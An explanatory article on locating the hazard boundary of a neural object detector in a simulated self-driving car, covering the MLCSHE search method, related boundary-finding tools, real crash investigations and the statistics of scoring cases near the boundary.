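# Finding the hazard boundary of an object detector in an autonomous vehicle by simulation-based search

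## An object detector inside a driving system, and why it is tested in simulation

An object detector is a neural network that turns a camera image into labelled boxes around vehicles, people and other objects. Self-driving cars depend on such detectors, and even good ones make errors. Many of these errors don't affect how a drive ends, but some lead to a crash in the wrong situation. A detector's hazard boundary separates the combinations of driving situation and detector behaviour in which the car meets a safety requirement from those in which it violates the requirement. An engineer who knows roughly where the boundary is can, for instance, build a component that triggers a fallback, such as stopping on the shoulder, before the car crosses it.

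Researchers look for the hazard boundary by running simulated drives and letting a search algorithm choose which drive to run next. Expert analysis alone is not enough, because the parts of a driving system interact in complex ways and the neural networks among them are opaque. Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, introduced a search method called MLCSHE (ML Component Safety Hazard Envelope) and tested it on a complete driving system in simulation.

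### One frame through the car

A modular driving system divides driving among separate programs, each of which uses the output of the one before. Suppose a car is following a van. The car's camera records an image, and the detector returns a box around the van, a label, and a confidence score for how strongly it supports the detection. The system usually drops boxes whose confidence is below a set threshold.

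A single image doesn't show speed, so a tracker matches the new box with boxes from earlier frames and works out from the shifts that the van is slowing down. A prediction module extends the motion of the van and other nearby road users a few seconds ahead. The planner picks a path and speed that keep clear of the predicted positions, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. These commands slow the car, which changes the position from which the camera sees the van in the next image, a fraction of a second later.

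Sharifi and colleagues represent a drive as a sequence of snapshots e₁, e₂, …, e_T of the surroundings. The image at step t shows e_t. The detector's boxes for that image help determine the vehicle's commands, which help determine e_{t+1}. An error at one step can therefore alter every later image.

Detection also matters in some newer systems that train the whole chain as a single model. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, changed how one such model, SparseDrive, learns to detect objects, giving more weight to the part of each object nearest the car. Its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

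A detector can fail in several ways. It can miss an object, or report one that does not exist and make the car brake unnecessarily. It can mislabel an object, so that the prediction module expects a cyclist to move at walking pace. It can detect an object late, and at 20 metres per second the car travels 10 metres during a half-second delay. It can also put the box in the wrong place, and errors in some directions are more dangerous than in others. Liao and colleagues give the example of two boxes for the same truck that are equally inaccurate by the standard measures. One is more dangerous because it places the truck too far away and leaves its near end uncovered, so the planner may treat that space as free.

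How long an error lasts also matters. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives to calculate the response each error would have required from the car. In one recording, a phantom object stayed about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds, and braking for it would have slowed the car by about 26 km/h in total. In another, the detector missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. Avoiding that vehicle would have required braking at up to 2.4 m/s², which is moderate on their scale.

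### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Developers usually grade a detector by comparing its boxes with the correct boxes for a set of recorded images. Precision is the share of reported boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Mean average precision, or mAP, combines the two across confidence thresholds and object classes. All three measures count every object alike. As Kaul and colleagues point out, missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead.

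Kaul and colleagues examined three detection systems on two public collections of recorded drives, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Counting errors can also rank two systems in the wrong order. On nuScenes, one of the collections, CenterPoint produced about 40,000 phantom cars and AB3DMOT about 36,000. But AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer, and CenterPoint's would have caused a third less needless braking. The braking and criticality estimates come from simple equations of motion, without a planner, and they tend to overstate the danger. Roughly 90% of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were not in the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues offer the scores for screening errors and say the scores do not replace tests of the full system.

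Average accuracy is still useful. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports a test of 16 detectors, each placed in the same driving system in CARLA, a driving simulator. The nuScenes Detection Score, a composite accuracy measure, correlated at 0.85 with how well the car drove. Liao and colleagues report correlations with the collision rate in simulation of 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the nuScenes score, and 0.925 for their own score, which also checks whether each box covers the side of the object facing the car. The 0.699 correlation means that mAP accounts for about half of the variation in collision rate between detectors (0.699² ≈ 0.49).

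An average score is useful for choosing a detector, but a detector with a high average can still fail badly on some drives, and the score does not help much with finding them. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a joint safety score for object and lane detection, identified safety-critical errors in a data set called DeepAccident that precision, recall and their combination, the F1 score, did not capture.

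### A harmless error and a fatal crash

Sharifi and colleagues give an example of a harmless error. The detector mislabels an animal crossing the road as a pedestrian, and the car correctly stops.

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72 mph (116 km/h) and pushed it into a stationary Toyota Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering the Mach-E and holding its speed in hands-free mode. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, recovered the Mach-E's data. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) lists what the combined camera and radar system registered ahead, five times a second, over the last two seconds before the crash.

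The log contains a moving vehicle at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones, and no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact. The Elantra appears 0.4 seconds before impact, 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5, and the car never braked.

Late detection alone does not explain the deaths. BlueCruise is partial automation, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system fails. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol and distraction, probably by a phone. It added that she was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to a stationary vehicle as a contributing factor only in a companion case, a fatal crash in San Antonio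 eight days earlier. In that crash, another Mach-E struck a stopped Honda at about 75 mph.

Still, the Philadelphia log is the more instructive of the two because it helps us judge what an earlier detection would have changed, which is perhaps less than one would expect. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary vehicles even when the sensors have detected them. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking when the sensors mistake signs and bridges for cars. The NTSB concluded that at the posted limit of 45 mph, the same car would have had a better chance of warning its driver earlier or of braking enough to make the crash less severe. Whether failing to detect a car leads to a death depends on the speed, the road and how the rest of the vehicle responds to a detection.

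A driverless car lacks the last safeguard of a human driver, and its failures can be just as hard to trace to one component. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, published an example in the summer of 2026. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 driving systems from Waymo, which operates driverless cars. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, to a failure to recognise the construction zone, or to both. The report describes no crash.

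### What a test has to specify

A scenario is everything outside the detector that a tester sets up for one drive: the road, route, weather, time of day and other road users. A scenario modelled on Philadelphia would include darkness, a curve in a work zone, two stopped cars and a vehicle ahead that swerves away late.

A safety requirement is a measurable rule for the whole vehicle. Sharifi and colleagues use the example of keeping at least 1.5 metres from any vehicle in front. Because the rule sets a distance, each drive gives a minimum distance as well as a pass or fail result. A car that came within 1.6 metres passed narrowly, and a search algorithm can use that margin. A hazard is a state of the vehicle and its surroundings that can lead to harm, and a violated requirement is the measurable sign of a hazard.

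Every system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. If that domain is dry roads in daylight, relying on the system on a rainy night is hazardous whatever the detector does. It can also be hard to notice that the car has left the domain. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal, in which Teslas were using the company's camera-based driver-assistance system in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla had installed software to detect when the cameras could no longer work properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. In further crashes found during the review, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The inquiry was still open in July, when the agency sent Tesla NHTSA's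 *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Finally, the test has to run in a closed loop, meaning that the car's actions change what its sensors record next. Grading boxes against recorded images is an open-loop test, since the recording stays the same whatever the detector outputs. With the phantom that lasted 19 seconds, a car with a working planner might have begun to brake within the first second or so, and every later image would have been different. In a closed loop, the planner decides again with each frame, so the car can recover from an error, but a small error can also grow.

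### Why simulate, and what CARLA leaves to chance

Sharifi and colleagues give cost and risk as the reasons for testing in a simulator. Both matter especially when mapping failures, because the map requires many failures that differ only slightly from one another. Physical tests cover few of the conditions such a map needs. When Ford built the two Mach-Es, the two main US testing programmes ran their automatic-braking tests against a stopped car at 25 mph or less, and the European programme at no more than about 50 mph. To find the speed between 45 and 72 mph at which the Philadelphia crash became unavoidable, someone would have to drive repeatedly at a stationary target in the dark, and the result would apply to only one curve and one kind of target.

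CARLA is an open-source driving simulator. At each time step, it tracks the road, the weather, the vehicles and the people, renders the image that the car's camera would record, receives the driving commands, and computes where everything will be next. Engineers call such a simulator high-fidelity because its images and motion are detailed enough for full driving software to run on them. Sharifi and colleagues connected CARLA to Pylot, an open-source driving system made of separate components, including an object detector. It would take separate tests to find out whether the results hold for a physical car.

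According to Sharifi and colleagues, the CARLA simulator moves pedestrians at random, so the same set-up can end safely on one run and in a violation on the next. The neural networks may also produce quite different outputs from two nearly identical inputs. A hazard boundary therefore has to be probabilistic.

Computing time also limits testing, because every simulated drive has to run the full driving software. Ten settings with five values each give almost ten million scenarios, even without varying the detector's behaviour. Testing them all is infeasible, and choosing scenarios at random wastes most runs on drives in which little happens.

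Evolutionary search is a common way to make better use of a limited number of simulations. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, which are often random. Here, each candidate could be a list of settings that defines a scenario. The algorithm simulates every candidate and computes its fitness, a number that measures how close it comes to what the tester is looking for. For example, fitness could depend on how small the gap to the car in front became. Selection favours the fittest candidates as parents of the next generation. Crossover combines parts of the parents into a new candidate, perhaps the weather of one and the traffic of the other. Mutation changes a setting at random to introduce values that neither parent had. The algorithm then simulates the new generation, and the cycle repeats until the tester stops it. The genetic algorithm is the standard version. It may not find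 the best candidate, and with many settings it may need more simulations than are practical to run.

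## What the hazard boundary separates

Searching for the hazard boundary requires an exact definition of a dangerous drive. Sharifi and colleagues base their definition on the record of a simulated drive, in which a vehicle s with a detector m goes through a scenario u.

### How a simulated drive gets its label

A simulated drive of T steps produces two records. The trace Π = ⟨e₁, e₂, …, e_T⟩ is the sequence of snapshots of the surroundings. The detector behaviour B = ⟨(in₁, out₁), …, (in_T, out_T)⟩ is the sequence of the detector's inputs and outputs. The input in_t is the camera image at step t after any preparation, such as conversion to greyscale, and out_t is the set of boxes that the detector returns for it.

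A function f then measures how badly the vehicle violated a safety requirement r. If f(r, Π) is greater than ε, a small tolerance the tester sets for each requirement, the case (u, B) is unsafe. Otherwise it is safe. Since f is computed from the trace and not from whether the boxes were correct, a drive with many wrong boxes is still safe if the car kept its distance.

Sharifi and colleagues give the distance to other vehicles as an example of f. That can't be right as written, because a larger distance would then count as a worse violation. Defining f as the required 1.5 metres minus the smallest gap during the drive fixes this. A car that came within 1.2 metres gets f = 0.3, and a car that never came closer than 4 metres gets f = −2.5. With ε = 0, the first drive is unsafe and the second is safe. This matches the rule in their experiments, where a drive is unsafe if the gap falls below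 1.5 metres at any time step. They chose such a short distance because cars queue closely at traffic lights, and a longer one would have flagged ordinary queues as violations.

A search chooses the scenario and the detector's outputs, and the simulator generates the input images. The search can't choose the images itself, because the scenario determines the first one and the detector's earlier bounding boxes affect the later ones. Sharifi and colleagues store the images with each case because a runtime monitor may need them later.

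The hazard boundary divides the space of all possible cases. The stated goal is to find the boundary "as precisely and completely as possible", which in practice means finding many cases close to it.

### A boundary small enough to draw

Suppose a case takes only two numbers. A car drives at speed v along a straight road towards a stopped vehicle. The detector reports nothing until the vehicle is at distance d, and from then on it reports a correct box in every frame. The car begins to brake 0.5 seconds after the first detection, slows at 6 m/s², and must stop at least 1.5 metres short. It covers 0.5v metres before braking and v²/(2 × 6) metres while braking, so the boundary is

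d = 0.5v + v²/12 + 1.5

| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Margin | First detection needed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 5.0 m | 8.3 m | 1.5 m | 14.8 m |
| 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 18.75 m | 1.5 m | 27.75 m |
| 20 m/s | 10.0 m | 33.3 m | 1.5 m | 44.8 m |

The first two terms are a special case of the safe-distance formula in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The formula reduces to vρ + v²/(2a), where ρ is the response time and a the braking rate, when the vehicle in front is stationary and the car behind does not accelerate during its response time.

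A case is safe if the detection distance is on or above the curve. At 15 m/s the curve is at 27.75 metres, so a detection at 30 metres leaves 2.25 metres to spare. The car covers that in 0.15 seconds, or three frames from a camera that records 20 images per second. If the detector misses the vehicle for a fourth frame, the case becomes unsafe. A detection at 30 metres is also unsafe at 16 m/s, where the curve is at 30.8 metres. At the 72 mph of the Philadelphia crash, this idealised car would need to detect the vehicle about 104 metres away.

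The goal has two parts: precision, which is closeness to the boundary, and completeness, which is coverage of the whole boundary. Two drives at 15 m/s, one unsafe with detection at 27.7 metres and one safe with detection at 27.8 metres, locate the boundary to within 10 centimetres at that speed. They add very little to completeness because the boundary moves with speed, and at 20 m/s it is 17 metres farther out.

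Finding many failures does not guarantee coverage either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 330 scenarios from DoppelTest, a program that generates tests for driving systems. Accidents occurred in 52 scenarios, but only four of these were distinct situations. The other accident scenarios were repeats in which only irrelevant objects differed.

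The curve depends on the brakes and the controller as well as the detector. If the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the detection distance needed at 15 m/s rises from 27.75 to 37.1 metres. If the brakes are unchanged but the controller waits 0.8 seconds before applying them, it rises to 32.25 metres. Either change makes the detection at 30 metres too late, although the detector is the same. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) similarly separates a driving system into the vehicle's dynamics, its controller and its perception module, and defines unsafe states for the system as a whole.

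Some unsafe cases are not caused by detection errors. If a bend hides the stopped vehicle until it is 20 metres away, the car cannot stop in time from 15 m/s, even with a perfect detector. Li, Sifakis and colleagues criticise test methods that create such situations and then fail the vehicle. The label "unsafe" is still correct, since the car violates the requirement, but it gives an engineer no reason to change the detector.

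The braking curve is also more regular than a real boundary is likely to be. Earlier detection and lower speed always help here, so if one drive is safe, every drive with a lower speed and a longer detection distance is safe too. Li, Sifakis and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a hard test implies passing the easier ones. They tested eight open autopilots, and most fell short on this property and on a related one, that a car able to complete a manoeuvre can also complete it from any point along the way.

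When merging onto a main road, for example, a car may wait safely if the gap in traffic is small but try to go and crash if the gap is somewhat larger, even though the larger gap is the easier case. An autopilot like that can have isolated unsafe regions inside a safe region, and a search that follows one stretch of the boundary will miss them.

There is usually no formula to explain the result either. In the braking example, anyone can see why 27 metres is too late at 15 m/s. But Sharifi and colleagues concede that for a full driving system, it is extremely difficult to explain why a detector's output leads to a violation in some scenarios and not in others. They reply that the violations are real whether or not engineers can interpret them, which is fair, although the violations occur in a simulator.

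### Performance, capability and hazard boundaries

Researchers use similar terms for boundaries in quite different spaces. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) looked for a "performance boundary" that divides scenarios by their outcome for one fixed vehicle.

Batsch and colleagues simulated a car with a radar approaching the end of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the opening angle of the radar, and recorded whether the car crashed. The car crashed in one run at 47.27 km/h, with the jam moving at 15.76 km/h and a radar angle of 11.36 degrees. It did not crash in another run at 46.97 km/h, with the jam moving at 15.30 km/h and an angle of 13.33 degrees. Their estimated boundary runs between these two points. They left out sensor uncertainty,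 so the parameter space does not include the errors a detector might make.

A capability boundary concerns the detector alone. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, define it as the border between conditions in which a detector meets a required accuracy and those in which it does not. They test the detector on labelled images with added fog, rain or darkness, with no driving involved. The boundary depends heavily on which detector is tested. When they used one detector's boundary to judge another, the share of wrong judgements rose from 0.95% to 34.50%.

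The hazard boundary covers scenarios and detector behaviours together, and the braking car makes the difference easy to see:

- **Performance boundary:** If the car's detector always finds stopped vehicles at 30 metres, only the speed can vary. The boundary is a single number, 15.7 m/s, above which the car can't stop in time.
- **Capability boundary:** This might be the density of fog at which the detector starts to miss too many vehicles. The car's speed and brakes play no part in it.
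- **Hazard boundary:** This is the whole curve, with both the speed and the detection distance free to vary.

The performance boundary is therefore the slice of the hazard boundary at d = 30. If the manufacturer installs a detector that finds stopped vehicles at 40 metres, the performance boundary moves to 18.7 m/s, while the hazard boundary stays the same.

The capability boundary is not directly linked to the curve in this way. A detector may fall well below the required accuracy in thick fog while the car drives slowly and safely. It may also easily meet the requirement in clear weather but miss the one vehicle the car needs to avoid.

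*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) gives a numerical example of why scenario and detector behaviour should be considered together. At high speed, a given probability of perception failure reduced safety more on open road than at intersections, while at low speed it reduced safety more at intersections.

### Why retraining might leave the boundary unchanged

Most earlier methods look for the boundary of one given component, so their results become invalid each time developers retrain the detector, which they do often. Sharifi and colleagues say their boundary avoids this problem because it describes combinations of scenario and behaviour "*without* referring to a specific MLC implementation" (MLC, or machine learning component, is their general term for a part such as the detector).

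If the scenario and the full sequence of boxes are fixed, the tracker, planner and controller receive the same boxes at the same moments, whichever network produced them. They then issue the same commands, so the car takes the same path and the drive gets the same label, leaving aside the simulator's random pedestrians. The search itself works this way, replacing the detector's boxes with its own.

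A retrained detector may still be less safe than the old one, so somebody has to compare its outputs with the boundary. Suppose retraining improves a detector's average accuracy, but it now finds stopped vehicles at 26 metres instead of 30. The boundary has not moved, but at 15 m/s the car is now on the hazardous side of it. If the argument holds, nobody has to find the boundary again after retraining.

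According to Sharifi's doctoral thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), which includes the same method, this requires the operational design domain and the system's architecture to stay the same.

The first condition matters because the domain sets the range of scenarios to search. Sharifi and colleagues searched only urban driving, and they acknowledge that switching to motorways would change which cases they find near the boundary.

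The second condition is too weak if taken literally. Worn brakes or different controller settings leave the architecture unchanged, but the braking example shows that either can move the boundary by metres. The condition should require everything after the detector to behave as it did before. The safety requirement also has to stay fixed, because raising the margin from 1.5 to 2 metres moves the whole curve up by half a metre.

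The argument also assumes that the detector affects the rest of the vehicle only through the outputs that the search can set. In Sharifi and colleagues' experiments, the detection module also outputs an uncertainty value for each label, but the search describes an object only by its label, its box coordinates, and the start and end times of detection. If a later component uses the uncertainty value, two detectors with identical boxes could make the vehicle drive differently.

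Computing time raises a similar problem. If a larger network takes an extra 0.05 seconds per image, a car moving at 15 m/s travels another 0.75 metres in that time, which is a third of the margin in the earlier example. The boundary reflects this delay only if the tester treats it as part of the detector's behaviour.

The argument seems to fail altogether for end-to-end systems, which use one large network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Sharifi notes that they lack the modularity of systems built from separate components. Retraining such a network can change how the car drives as well as what it detects, so the boundary has no fixed part of the vehicle to describe. Sharifi still expects the ideas to be useful for end-to-end systems, but the claim that the boundary is independent of the detector would need a new argument.

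So the claim holds for a modular car as long as the engineers change only the detector. This makes it narrower than it first appears, but it is still valuable because a manufacturer may well retrain the detector many times without changing the brakes.

### Behaviours that no detector would produce

A search that chooses the detector's bounding boxes can also choose absurd ones. On a clear day at noon, it might omit a bus directly ahead for the whole drive and report a nonexistent pedestrian crossing the road. A trained network may never make such errors, so it is reasonable to ask why it matters which side of the boundary such a case falls on.

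Sharifi and colleagues accept that some of the behaviours will be "unfeasible-in-practice" for a given detector, and say it is hard to know beforehand which ones. They argue that these cases do no harm because they are a part of the space "that will never be reached at run-time".

For a runtime monitor, this is mostly right. If the car never comes near a dangerous case, the monitor never raises an alarm about it. And leaving out a behaviour because it looks impossible is risky, since the next version of the detector may produce it.

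The reply is weaker for the search itself. A simulation takes about five minutes on average, so simulating impossible behaviours leaves less time for those that occur. Impossible cases can also distort the estimated danger of possible ones, because MLCSHE estimates the danger around a case from the share of unsafe cases among all its simulated neighbours, including any that no real detector could produce. And a search may find hundreds of cases spread widely along the boundary but very few in the part that real detectors approach.

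The boundary also doesn't show how often a detector will cross it. Perception error models are statistical stand-ins for a detector that produce errors about as often as the real one does, and in similar conditions. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) describes earlier work that used these models to estimate how often an automatic emergency braking system would fail. According to that work, photorealistic simulation may not be essential if the model represents the main features and probabilities of the errors well enough.

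Those probabilities are specific to one detector. Retraining changes them, so the developer has to measure them again. Restricting the search to realistic errors would bring back the dependence on the detector that Sharifi and colleagues want to avoid.

One compromise is to rule out only behaviour that would be implausible for any detector, and the researchers do some of this. In early trials, the search could set every box freely, and the reported objects wandered around the image with no consistent direction. The researchers therefore let the search set only the first and last box of each object and filled in the boxes between them along a straight line. This removes many absurd behaviours but also excludes some realistic ones. The experiments allowed at most two such paths per drive, so the search could not represent a detector that repeatedly loses the car ahead and finds it again.

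## Locating a boundary when outcomes are uncertain

In the braking example, one curve separates every safe case from every unsafe one. But when a full driving system runs in a simulator, safe and unsafe drives can lie side by side, and the same drive can end differently when repeated. Some researchers place the boundary between two nearly identical inputs with opposite outcomes. Sharifi and colleagues instead estimate what share of the drives around a given case are unsafe.

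### Why similar drives end differently

Some of the variation is due to chance, including CARLA's random pedestrians and differences in timing. The simulator and the driving software aren't perfectly synchronized, so the software may receive slightly different images on each run (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023, *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*). Testers call a test "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others, and *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) cites evidence that flaky tests are common in driving simulators.

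The rest of the variation comes from the vehicle's own software. In the search by Sharifi and colleagues, the detector's network adds no variation, because the search replaces its boxes. But the components that receive the boxes can still react strongly to a small change. Suppose a tracker matches a new box to a van only if it overlaps the van's previous box by a certain amount. If the box shifts by a few more pixels, the tracker starts a new track with no history, and the prediction module no longer has the data showing that the van is slowing down. A planner can also switch from waiting to merging because of a tiny difference in the predicted gap, which makes two nearly identical drives very different from then on.

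*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a program called Foresee, which looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended without a failure, then makes small changes to the state of the simulation around each one. These drives contained many near misses, and minimal changes turned many of them into failures.

### Two nearby inputs with opposite outcomes

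If failures are that close to successes, a natural way to mark the border is to find a failure and a success that are as close together as possible. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a tool that collects pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not, and tries to spread the pairs along the whole border.

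In the DeepJanus driving test, a neural network steers a simulated car along an empty road, and the car fails if it leaves its lane. The input is the shape of the road, which is set by a short list of control points. DeepJanus starts with a road the car can handle, copies it, and moves one control point in the copy. It then simulates both roads and records the car's smallest margin on each. The margin is half the lane width minus the car's distance from the centre of the lane, so the smallest margin is negative if the car left the lane.

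An evolutionary search changes the pairs of roads and judges them by two numbers. The first is the product of the two margins, which the search tries to minimise. Margins of 0.5 and 0.2 metres give 0.1. Margins of 0.3 and −0.1 metres give a negative product, so the border runs between the two roads. DeepJanus sets any negative product to −1, the best possible value. If both roads lead to failure, both margins are negative and the product is positive again, so the search moves back towards the border.

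The second number rewards variety:

f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair already in the archive) − k × (distance between the two roads of the pair)

The search tries to maximize f₁, in which the constant k weights the similarity of the two roads. When a new pair closely resembles one in the archive, DeepJanus keeps the pair whose two roads are more similar.

Riccio and Tonella tested two versions of the steering network. The weaker one was trained on a single wavy road, and the stronger one on that road and 30 varied ones. They checked the roads on which the car failed against American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14 metres) at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only one of the stronger network's 142 roads met the guideline, by 11 centimetres, compared with 56 of the weaker network's 229. The stronger network's boundary therefore lay almost entirely among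 roads with curves tighter than recommended.

Two networks that read handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. People could still recognise 82 of 90 digits that the weaker network misread, compared with 69 of 90 for the stronger one. The border should also lie farther from a straight road for the stronger steering network than for the weaker one. It did on average, but the difference was statistically significant only for the roads the car could handle.

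Biagiola and Tonella's tool, GenBo, keeps the road fixed and varies the car's starting position, direction and speed, because a car that completes a track without trouble may still be unable to recover from an awkward position on it. Two starting states count as close if they differ by no more than 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees. The car succeeds if it stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. In one pair GenBo found, the car started from the same place and in the same direction both times, but stayed in its lane at about 24 km/h and left it at about 27 km/h.

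GenBo begins with two close states from which the car succeeds. It makes both harder step by step by moving the car away from the lane centre, turning it or speeding it up, which produces a list of pairs in order of difficulty. GenBo simulates the last pair, and if the car fails from both states, it tries the pair in the middle of the list. It keeps halving the list until it finds a pair with one success and one failure. The halving works best if each step is harder than the one before, and Biagiola and Tonella found that the car tended to stray further from the centre as the steps progressed.

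GenBo was tested on four versions of a lane-keeping network from different stages of training, and on an autopilot that knows the exact shape of the track. With up to 400 simulations per search, not counting repeats, GenBo found 6.11 pairs on average, while a simpler evolutionary algorithm found 1.82. GenBo's average was 10.7 pairs for the least trained network, 5.89 for the best trained and 1.33 for the autopilot.

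These borders are specific to one network, unlike the hazard boundary as Sharifi and colleagues define it. For instance, the second of the four versions recovered in 96% of the runs from states in which the first had failed. Borders specific to one network suit Biagiola and Tonella, who also use the pairs to retrain that network.

### When a pair misleads

Sharifi and colleagues object that a pair with opposite outcomes may be far from the hazard boundary. Violations also occur inside mostly safe regions, where a violation can be paired with a safe neighbour.

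A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious this could be. Suppose 95% of the space is a safe region where each drive fails by chance on 2% of runs, and the other 5% is a border zone where half of all runs fail. If someone picks two neighbouring cases and runs each once, the probability that the outcomes differ is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 3.9% in the safe region and 50% in the border zone. But the safe region is so much larger that it still produces about 60% of the pairs with opposite outcomes.

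Repeating the runs removes most of these false pairs. Biagiola and Tonella call their pairs "inherently flaky" for this reason. When GenBo finds one, it simulates both states three more times and keeps the pair only if the outcomes differ at least twice. In the invented example, this rule would reduce the safe region's share of the pairs from 60% to about 1%. (GenBo later repeats each surviving pair ten times, but keeps it if the outcomes differ even once, which is a lenient test.)

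Repeating the simulation does not help with a failure that recurs every time but has only safe drives around it. For example, the planner might mishandle one exact arrangement of vehicles. A developer would want to find and fix this failure, but it is less useful for a runtime monitor, which would raise alarms throughout a region where nearly every drive is safe. The objection is therefore strongest for monitoring, the use that Sharifi and colleagues have in mind. They illustrate the objection with a drawing and did not run DeepJanus on their own driving system, so nobody knows how many of its pairs would have been misleading there.

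### Counting unsafe neighbours

Sharifi and colleagues call a region unsafe at threshold p if the proportion of unsafe cases in it is higher than p. A region that is unsafe at 5% can therefore consist mostly of safe cases, but a case drawn from it at random has a more than 5% chance of violating the safety requirement.

This definition allows a region of any shape and size. Taken literally, a single unsafe case is an unsafe region by itself, since 100% of it is unsafe. The definition becomes useful only when the size of the region is fixed, and the neighbourhood does this. For a case x and a radius δ, the neighbourhood contains every case x′ within that distance:

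N(x, δ) = {x′ : dist(x, x′) ≤ δ}

If the share of unsafe cases in the neighbourhood is close to p, then x is close to the boundary.

Nobody can simulate every case in a neighbourhood, so the share has to be an estimate. If the search has simulated n cases in the neighbourhood, including x itself, and k were unsafe, the estimate is p̂ = k/n. Four unsafe cases out of 40 and 40 out of 400 both give 10%, but the second estimate is much more reliable. To take this into account, Sharifi and colleagues use the Wilson confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true share:

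[p̂ + γ/2 ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + γ/(4n))] / (1 + γ), where γ = z²/n

The simplest textbook interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, has zero width when no neighbour is unsafe. After 20 safe drives out of 20, it would imply that the true unsafe share is certainly zero. The 95% Wilson interval for the same drives runs from 0 to 16%, which is more sensible.

The boundary score measures how far the true share could plausibly be from the threshold. If L and U are the lower and upper ends of the interval, then

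score = max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p)

The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Sharifi and colleagues call the score "fitness" and use their search algorithm to minimize it.

The paper's example uses a threshold of p = 0.05. One case has an estimated share of 10%, give or take 5 percentage points, and another has 50%, give or take 10. In the first case, the true share could be as high as 15%, which is 0.10 above the threshold, so the score is 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. In the second, it could be as high as 60%, so the score is 0.55/0.95 = 0.579. The first case is closer to the boundary because its score is lower.

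The experiments used p = 0.1. At that threshold, the formula gives these scores:

| Unsafe neighbours | Estimated share | 95% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 4.0–23.1% | 0.145 |
| 40 of 400 | 10% | 7.4–13.3% | 0.037 |
| 20 of 40 | 50% | 35.2–64.8% | 0.609 |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–8.8% | 0.111 |

The last row is a problem because a case whose 40 neighbours are all safe gets a better score than a case with 4 unsafe neighbours out of 40, although the second matches the threshold exactly. This happens because the first case's interval, from 0 to 8.8%, stays within 0.1 of p, while the second's extends to 23.1%. Any entirely safe neighbourhood with at least 16 simulated cases gets the same score of 0.111.

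A search needs a strict cut-off for what counts as close to the boundary. A cut-off of 0.1 or lower excludes every entirely safe neighbourhood. But Sharifi and colleagues also report results for cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.2. At 0.2, a case qualifies even if it has ten simulated neighbours and all of them are safe. Some of the cases they count at these two cut-offs may therefore be well inside a safe region.

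### How many simulations a low score requires

The number of neighbours needed for a given score follows from the same formula. The two ends of the Wilson interval are the values q that satisfy

(p̂ − q)² = z²q(1 − q)/n

For a score of s at p = 0.1, neither end may be more than d = 0.9s from the threshold. The smallest n is the one at which both ends just reach these limits, u = 0.1 + d and l = 0.1 − d. Solving for n gives

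n = z²(√(u(1 − u)) + √(l(1 − l)))² / (4d²)

For a score of 0.05, d is 0.045, so the interval has to fit between 5.5% and 14.5%. This takes about 160 neighbours.

| Score | Fewest neighbours | Unsafe share at that number | Neighbours needed if exactly 10% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 30 | 4.6% | about 73 |
| 0.05 | about 160 | 9.0% | about 235 |
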